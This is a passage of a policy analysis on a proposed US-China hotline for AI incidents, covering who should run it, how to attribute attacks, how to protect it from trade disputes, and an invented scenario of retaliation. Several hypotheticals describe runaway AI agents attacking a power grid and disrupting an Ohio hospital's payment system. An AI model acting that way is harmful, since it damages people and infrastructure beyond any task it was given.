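The CNAS proposal uses the same example, along with an AI system that launches a cyberattack on the wrong target. It suggests that the revived military talks should work out how to tell accidents from intended uses. The maritime consultations would be a natural place to start with drone ships, since the same officers review the encounter rules every year. Those rules rely heavily on crews who can see and radio each other, so they need additions for uncrewed vessels.

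Melanie Sisson recommended to VOA that a nuclear-command incident go straight to the leaders. The main reason to do this is time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. If faulty software showed one approaching, a civilian office that spent 20 minutes confirming the report and finding the right general would use up most of that time. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). KJZZ adds that they agreed to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, but they announced no procedure for a false alarm.

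### When nobody knows who is attacking

The 2023 balloon incident shows that a civilian explanation may carry little weight when the other government suspects the military. China's foreign ministry expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian weather airship blown off course. Washington concluded it was built for surveillance and shot it down. The Pentagon later said the balloon had not collected intelligence while over the United States. Chinese diplomats may not have known exactly what it was carrying, and American officials had no quick way to check their account.

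AI makes this confusion more likely, because soldiers, companies and criminals can all use the same model. In 2025 the Pentagon gave four American AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. If an agent built on one of their models shut down a power grid in southern China, Beijing could not tell from the model's name whether the agent came from a laboratory test, a military unit or a criminal using a stolen password.

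A plain denial would do little to reassure Chinese officials if a guilty US government would be almost as likely to issue one as an innocent one. Suppose the officials think there is a 15% chance that the US government ordered the attack, and that it would issue a denial in 95% of cases if it had not and in 90% if it had. A denial should then lower their suspicion only to about 14%.

Now suppose Washington names the laboratory and sends records of its test that match the power company's own logs. If an innocent government could do this 60% of the time, and a guilty one, which would have to forge the records, only 5% of the time, the suspicion falls to about 1.4%. These percentages are invented, but whatever the exact figures, evidence is persuasive when a guilty government would find it hard to produce. An offer to stop the attack is less persuasive, because a government that had ordered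 it could also stop it.

The same numbers also imply that if Beijing expects matching records and none arrive, its suspicion should rise to about 30%, even though an innocent government would fail to produce them 40% of the time. A laboratory that took a week to search its records could make an innocent Washington look guilty. The two governments would therefore need to agree on how long a search may reasonably take, and the office running the search should send updates before it has an answer.

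The civilian office should say only what it can establish, such as whether a company's agent was involved and whether it has stopped. Any statement that the armed forces did not order the attack should come from someone who would know, over the military line or the leaders' link. If the two statements are kept separate and the military denial later proves false, Chinese officials may still trust the civilian office about the next laboratory accident.

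Officials also need a way to choose a line before they know who is responsible for an attack. They could choose based on what was hit, which they will usually know. An attack on a hospital could be raised first on the civilian line, while one on a missile warning satellite should go to the military line and the leaders at once, even if a student turns out to have caused it.

### Comparing three designs

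The two governments could build a separate civilian line, add an AI procedure to the existing military phone lines, or build a civilian line with a rule for passing some cases to the armed forces or the leaders. CNAS's proposal is closest to using the military. In a RealClearWire article, retired officer Mike Lyons calls for dedicated hotlines for AI "glitches" as part of a wider agreement on military AI. His plan would also put the military in the lead.

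| | Separate civilian line | AI procedure on military telephones | Civilian line with a transfer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel most likely to interrupt it | Trade or chips, while economic officials are in charge | Taiwan | Either, but one half might survive |
| Staffing at night | Needs a new duty office or an existing one | Command centres are open, but officers need permission to answer | Needs a civilian duty office linked to the command centres |
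| Effect of section 1201 | None on civilian officials | Limits what American officers can explain | Applies to the military half |
| Accident at a laboratory | Suits it well | Could look like a military matter | Suits it well |
| Collision of drones | Poor access to commanders | Suits it well | Works if the transfer is quick |
| Attack of unknown origin | Can question laboratories but cannot speak for the forces | Can speak for the forces but knows little about laboratories | Can do both |
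| Dependence on the military memorandum | None | Probably considerable | Only for the military half |

The combined design covers the most cases and looks best, but it can go wrong in more ways. Passing a case to the military could alarm the other side. The two offices could reduce that risk by routinely copying every message to military duty officers for information. But that would make officials in each country wonder whether the other was using the civilian line to gather intelligence. The offices might prefer to copy only the time, the target and whether the incident was continuing.

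The transfer rule should be short enough to apply without a meeting. Either office could transfer a case if the affected system belonged to the armed forces, a weapon was involved, either side had raised its alert level, or nobody had identified the source after a fixed time, perhaps two hours. The civilian line would stay open throughout, because engineers would still have to stop the agent.

The rule would also need an alternative for periods when Beijing was not answering military calls, because calls about the most dangerous incidents would otherwise go unanswered. During those periods, the office could go straight to the leaders' link and keep sending facts over the civilian line.

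Having a civilian line as well as a military one would help less than simple arithmetic suggests. If the military line were out of use 29% of the time and the civilian one 10% (an invented figure), and the interruptions were unrelated, both would be down together only about 3% of the time. But the interruptions would be related, as Beijing's countermeasures of August 2022 showed, and a crisis over Taiwan is also when an AI accident would be easiest to mistake for an attack.

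The two governments could open the civilian line first and confine it to the fact-finding that Qi Haotian suggested. Even then, officials would need at least an emergency number for the leaders' staff from the first day, because an incident affecting nuclear command could happen before the memorandum is in place.

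## Arrangements that could protect the channel from trade disputes

If a civilian line opens before the military memorandum is ready, it will probably open under the trade negotiators, Bessent and He Lifeng. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Greer said the September talks left out controls on both AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Tariffs, however, stayed on the same agenda as the channel. The two governments could protect the channel more firmly through their choice of operator, the document they sign, the rules for using the line, and backups for when it fails, though none of these would stop a president determined to cut it off.

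### Who should run it

Moving the channel to an office outside the trade team would mainly protect it from being suspended. If trade talks collapsed, the duty officers would still have a budget and someone to report to. The move would do less to stop either government from demanding a trade concession in return for opening the channel, because the leaders have to approve it whichever office runs it.

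American aviation offers a useful precedent. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, has collected the reports instead. However, no American office is as neutral towards China as NASA is towards pilots.

| US office | Likely Chinese counterpart | Main advantage | Part in economic disputes |
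|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | He Lifeng's office | Bessent and He can call their presidents | Negotiates tariffs and lists companies for financial sanctions |
| State Department | Foreign ministry | Already runs a round-the-clock centre for nuclear notices | Imposes some sanctions |
| Commerce Department's AI standards centre | No single equivalent | Tests advanced models | Belongs to the department that administers export controls |
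| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Internet regulator and its emergency team | Helps the victims of hacking every day | Its parent department has joined in warnings about doing business in China |

The Treasury has become more involved in chip policy this year. In May, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that decisions on H200 sales belonged to Commerce, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that by November the Treasury had helped write the chip rule that Commerce issued. If the Treasury ran the channel, Chinese officials would report AI accidents to a department that also helps decide how much computing power their companies can rent.

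Commerce's AI standards centre has the most relevant expertise, but its annual budget is only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British equivalent, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Chinese officials would also know that its staff work in the same department as the people who enforce the chip rules. Beijing would struggle to find a counterpart for the centre, because Chinese oversight of AI is, according to Delo, scattered among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning agency and others, and many of the best specialists work in institutes that cannot make a company hand over its logs.

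CISA knows how to contain an intrusion, but it would be an awkward partner for any Chinese agency because it has publicly accused Chinese state hackers of hiding inside American infrastructure. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, also joined the State Department and Greer's office on 30 November in warning American companies about China's new laws, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

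The State Department looks the best of the four, mainly because its nuclear centre already sends short, formatted notices at any hour. But in October it sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, according to KSAT's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). It also approves arms sales to Taiwan, so moving the channel there would make it less exposed to trade disputes but more exposed to disputes over Taiwan.

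Moving the channel out of the Treasury could also make the leaders harder to reach. An American duty officer would have to go through Secretary of State Marco Rubio's staff, and a Chinese one through the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission, which Xi chairs. The governments could keep Bessent and He as emergency contacts for reaching the two presidents without letting them run the line. Bessent and He would probably still have to negotiate the working rules, since nobody else is known to have a mandate to. To keep the temporary arrangement from becoming permanent, the rules should set a date for the handover, perhaps 60 days after signing.

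### What the two governments should sign

In an exchange of notes, two governments send each other short signed letters with the same text. If the notes dealt only with the channel, had no expiry date and required six months' notice of withdrawal, they would partly protect the channel from both kinds of linkage. A government that wanted to suspend the channel would have to break a written promise or wait six months. A government that wanted a trade concession for signing would have to record the concession in another document or keep it secret.

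Signing also creates an occasion to make demands. US law requires the administration to send Congress the text of international agreements and, since 2023, of important non-binding documents. Giving the notes a more modest title would therefore not keep them from hostile members of Congress. A government could also ignore a notice period, as Russia did with New START.

Setting up the channel through a clause in a trade package would be quicker, because the leaders already want the package. But it would also offer the weakest protection, since either government could withhold the clause to get better terms elsewhere, and the channel could lapse with the rest of the package. The last extension of the trade truce ran for two months, and renewing the channel on that schedule would give each side six chances a year to ask for concessions.

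If a practice is unwritten, negotiators have no signature to withhold. The November understanding on human control of military AI took this form. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest the 2024 nuclear statement as a model for future understandings. This model works for a policy each government would follow anyway, but an alert line needs matching equipment, codes and duty rosters. If an unwritten practice stopped, neither side could point to a promise the other had broken.

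The notes should be short, because a long rulebook might never get signed. According to VOA, McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. Message formats and telephone numbers could go in an annex that the two offices can change on their own, so that a software update does not need approval from trade negotiators.

### Rules for using the line

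Each government could agree to send warnings whatever the other does. This would protect the channel from suspension, because Chinese silence would not give Washington a reason to stop its own warnings. The rule would be easier to keep if the first message were brief and protected the sender, as missile launch notices do. It would be harder to keep if Washington sent five warnings in a year and received none. Members of Congress would ask what the country was getting in return, and officials could not easily tell whether Chinese laboratories had avoided incidents or Beijing had not reported them.

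Weekly test messages would reveal within seven days that the line had stopped working. If staff relied on real incidents instead, they would wait an average of 50 months for the first one, at the 2% monthly risk assumed earlier. A person should have to answer each test, perhaps by replying to a simple question, because an automatic receipt proves only that the equipment is on. Tests would not stop a government from demanding a trade concession in return for opening the channel. They would also give an angry government an easy way to make a small protest, by skipping one. The two offices should therefore handle missed tests privately at first.

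The two governments could also pledge to keep the line open during disputes. Wording such as "whatever the state of relations" would be better than a list of protected situations, because they would argue over whether the list should include Taiwan. No court would enforce the pledge, and a government could keep the line open while saying nothing useful. A requirement to confirm every message within 30 minutes would at least make part of the pledge measurable.

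The hardest rule to write concerns what governments may do with the information they receive. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent breaks into an American bank while running on Nvidia chips rented in Malaysia. In a full warning, Chinese officials would tell Washington about both the break-in and the chips. If the Commerce Department could use the warning to cut off the data centre, those officials would have a strong reason not to send it.

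A bar on using messages to justify sanctions or export controls would remove some of that fear. It might also reduce the pressure for a concession in exchange for opening the channel, by making it less risky to join. But US law limits what American negotiators can promise. The October sanctions came under a 2023 act that requires penalties for significant theft of American trade secrets, as China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains. The State Department could not agree to ignore such a theft just because Beijing had mentioned it in a message. It could agree not to use the message as evidence, while leaving investigators free to act on what they found independently.

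Officials cannot forget what they have read, however, and investigators might learn from a message where to look. Each office could withhold messages from staff who work on sanctions or licences and keep a record of everyone who opens one. The other government would still have to trust that record.

### Backups if the line goes quiet

Backups reduce what either government can gain by withholding the official channel. In the earlier bargaining example, one government valued the channel at 10 and the other at 2, which produced a concession of 4. If other contacts could do 60% of the channel's job, it would be worth only 4 and 0.8 to them, and the concession would fall to 1.6. The average loss from suspension would also fall, from 1 unit a month to 0.4. But the government ordering the suspension would lose less too, so it might suspend the channel more freely as a protest.

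Computer emergency teams are the most practical backup. CISA and China's national team, CNCERT, both belong to FIRST, a global association of teams that respond to hacking. Their technicians could exchange the addresses an AI agent was using and ask each other to block them. But FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of new US export controls, so trade disputes can disrupt technical contacts too. China's internet regulator also oversees CNCERT and could order it to stay silent.

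Engineers at the laboratories would know most about a runaway agent and could act fastest. Some may already know whom to call, since Chinese and Western groups have held a dozen unofficial discussions of AI safety since 2023, according to Thorbecke. But legal risks would slow them down. Washington put the Chinese developer Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, and an American company's lawyers would want to know whether sending it technical help required a licence. In China, Delo reports, the government has sent officials into laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. An engineer there would probably ask those officials before answering an American rival. The laboratories also could not say whether their governments had ordered an attack.

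A third country could pass messages, as Switzerland has long done between Washington and Tehran. This would be slow, and the intermediary would learn about the incident, so it would be more useful for restoring a suspended channel than for the first hours of an emergency. Singapore, which might otherwise be a natural choice, has a stake in the dispute because the November chip rule requires licences for shipments there. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes would not help much, since China is not a member.

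### Congress, chip controls and the January deadline

Trump and Xi could lose control of the channel even if both want to keep it out of trade disputes. The new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, a week before the truce lapses. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that he expects a more "tit-for-tat, competitive dynamic" then, with China again restricting rare earth exports.

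Congress could tie the channel to trade disputes through the budget. Since 2011 a clause in annual spending laws, known as the Wolf Amendment, has restricted NASA's direct cooperation with China. A similar clause could deny money to the AI duty office until the president certified that China had stopped smuggling chips. Trump would be unlikely to veto a whole spending bill over one small office. The office would need about ten people to keep an officer and a technical specialist on duty at all times, since covering one desk around the clock takes about five. The State Department could probably pay for that from existing funds, although a determined Congress could still forbid it.

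The members of Congress most worried about AI could cause a different problem if they tried to use the channel to limit AI laboratories, because Beijing would then have a better case for asking for compensation. VOA reports that one Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

Chip disputes are unlikely to end soon, so the channel will probably remain exposed to them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a visit to Washington where several people said the United States needed stricter controls to get further ahead before it could slow down safely. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, so officials can always justify another round of controls.

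Each round of US measures requires Chinese officials to find a response. In August 2026 they combined tighter export controls on drones, a security review of imported printers and copiers, and penalties for six American entities, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). An official compiling the next list might add cutting off the AI channel simply because no Chinese exporter would lose sales, even if Xi had never planned to use the channel as leverage.

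The truce deadline of 10 January creates a third risk. If the channel's working rules are nearly finished in December, either team may hold them back to have something to offer or announce by the deadline. Washington has also raised the stakes by warning that its planned 20% tariff on Chinese goods could double if the trade talks collapse, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. To reduce this risk, officials from outside the trade team could sign the notes on another date, without the leaders present. The notes might then take longer, because there would be no summit deadline like the one that helped produce the September agreement.

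### A design and one round of retaliation

The strongest of these safeguards fit together in a fairly small arrangement.

| Part | Rule | Mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Duty offices in the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, with technical staff; Bessent and He only as contacts for the leaders | Suspension |
| Document | Exchange of notes covering nothing else, with no expiry date and six months' notice of withdrawal | Both |
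| Warnings | A brief first message, sent whatever the other side does and confirmed within 30 minutes | Suspension |
| Tests | One a week, answered by a person; a missed test leads to a same-day call between emergency teams | Suspension, especially an unannounced one |
| Use of information | No message may serve as evidence for sanctions or export controls; each office records who reads it | Both |
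| Reopening | Each government decides separately that it will make no concession to restore a suspended line | Both |

The last rule may be the hardest to keep. Washington made a concession over the Chinese police laboratory in 2023, and it might make another for the channel after a serious AI accident.

In this invented scenario, the offices open in late January 2027, after another short extension of the truce. On 17 February, the real deadline for overseas data centres, Commerce refuses most requests to keep serving Chinese companies and extends its licensing rule to three more countries. Two days later China again bans exports of gallium and germanium to the United States and cancels the next meeting of the Board of Trade.

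Suppose an official in Beijing suggests cutting the AI channel as well. Formal withdrawal would take until August, too late to affect this dispute. Ignoring messages would be quicker, but the Americans would notice at the next weekly test, and China would be openly breaking a recent promise. Cancelling a trade meeting would not close the channel either, because the foreign ministry's duty office runs it independently of those meetings. The official's idea is dropped, and the weekly test goes ahead.

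On 25 February an agent from a Chinese laboratory, running on rented chips in Malaysia, disrupts the payment system of a hospital group in Ohio. The laboratory takes nine hours to tell the authorities. Chinese officials hesitate, because the full story would confirm that the laboratory uses the computing power Washington has just tried to cut off. But their first message does not have to mention hardware. In it they give the time and the target, state that nobody ordered the attack, and confirm that the agent has stopped. CISA passes this to the hospital group and checks it against the logs. American officials now have evidence that the attack was not retaliation for the chip rule.

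A month later Commerce traces the Malaysian address from the hospital's logs and penalises the data centre. The notes allow this, but Chinese officials suspect that the investigation began with their message, and the foreign ministry's office misses a test. CNCERT answers CISA's call that afternoon and blames maintenance. Washington keeps sending its own tests and offers nothing in return for a reply. It shows the Chinese embassy the hospital's complaint to Commerce, which is dated before the message arrived, and the list of people who had read the message. The foreign ministry's office resumes tests two weeks later.

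The outcome could easily be worse. A congressional committee might demand the message and leak it, and Beijing would then probably share less information in the next one. If Washington approved the delayed arms package for Taiwan in the same month, Chinese leaders might order the foreign ministry to cut the line immediately, ignoring the notice period.
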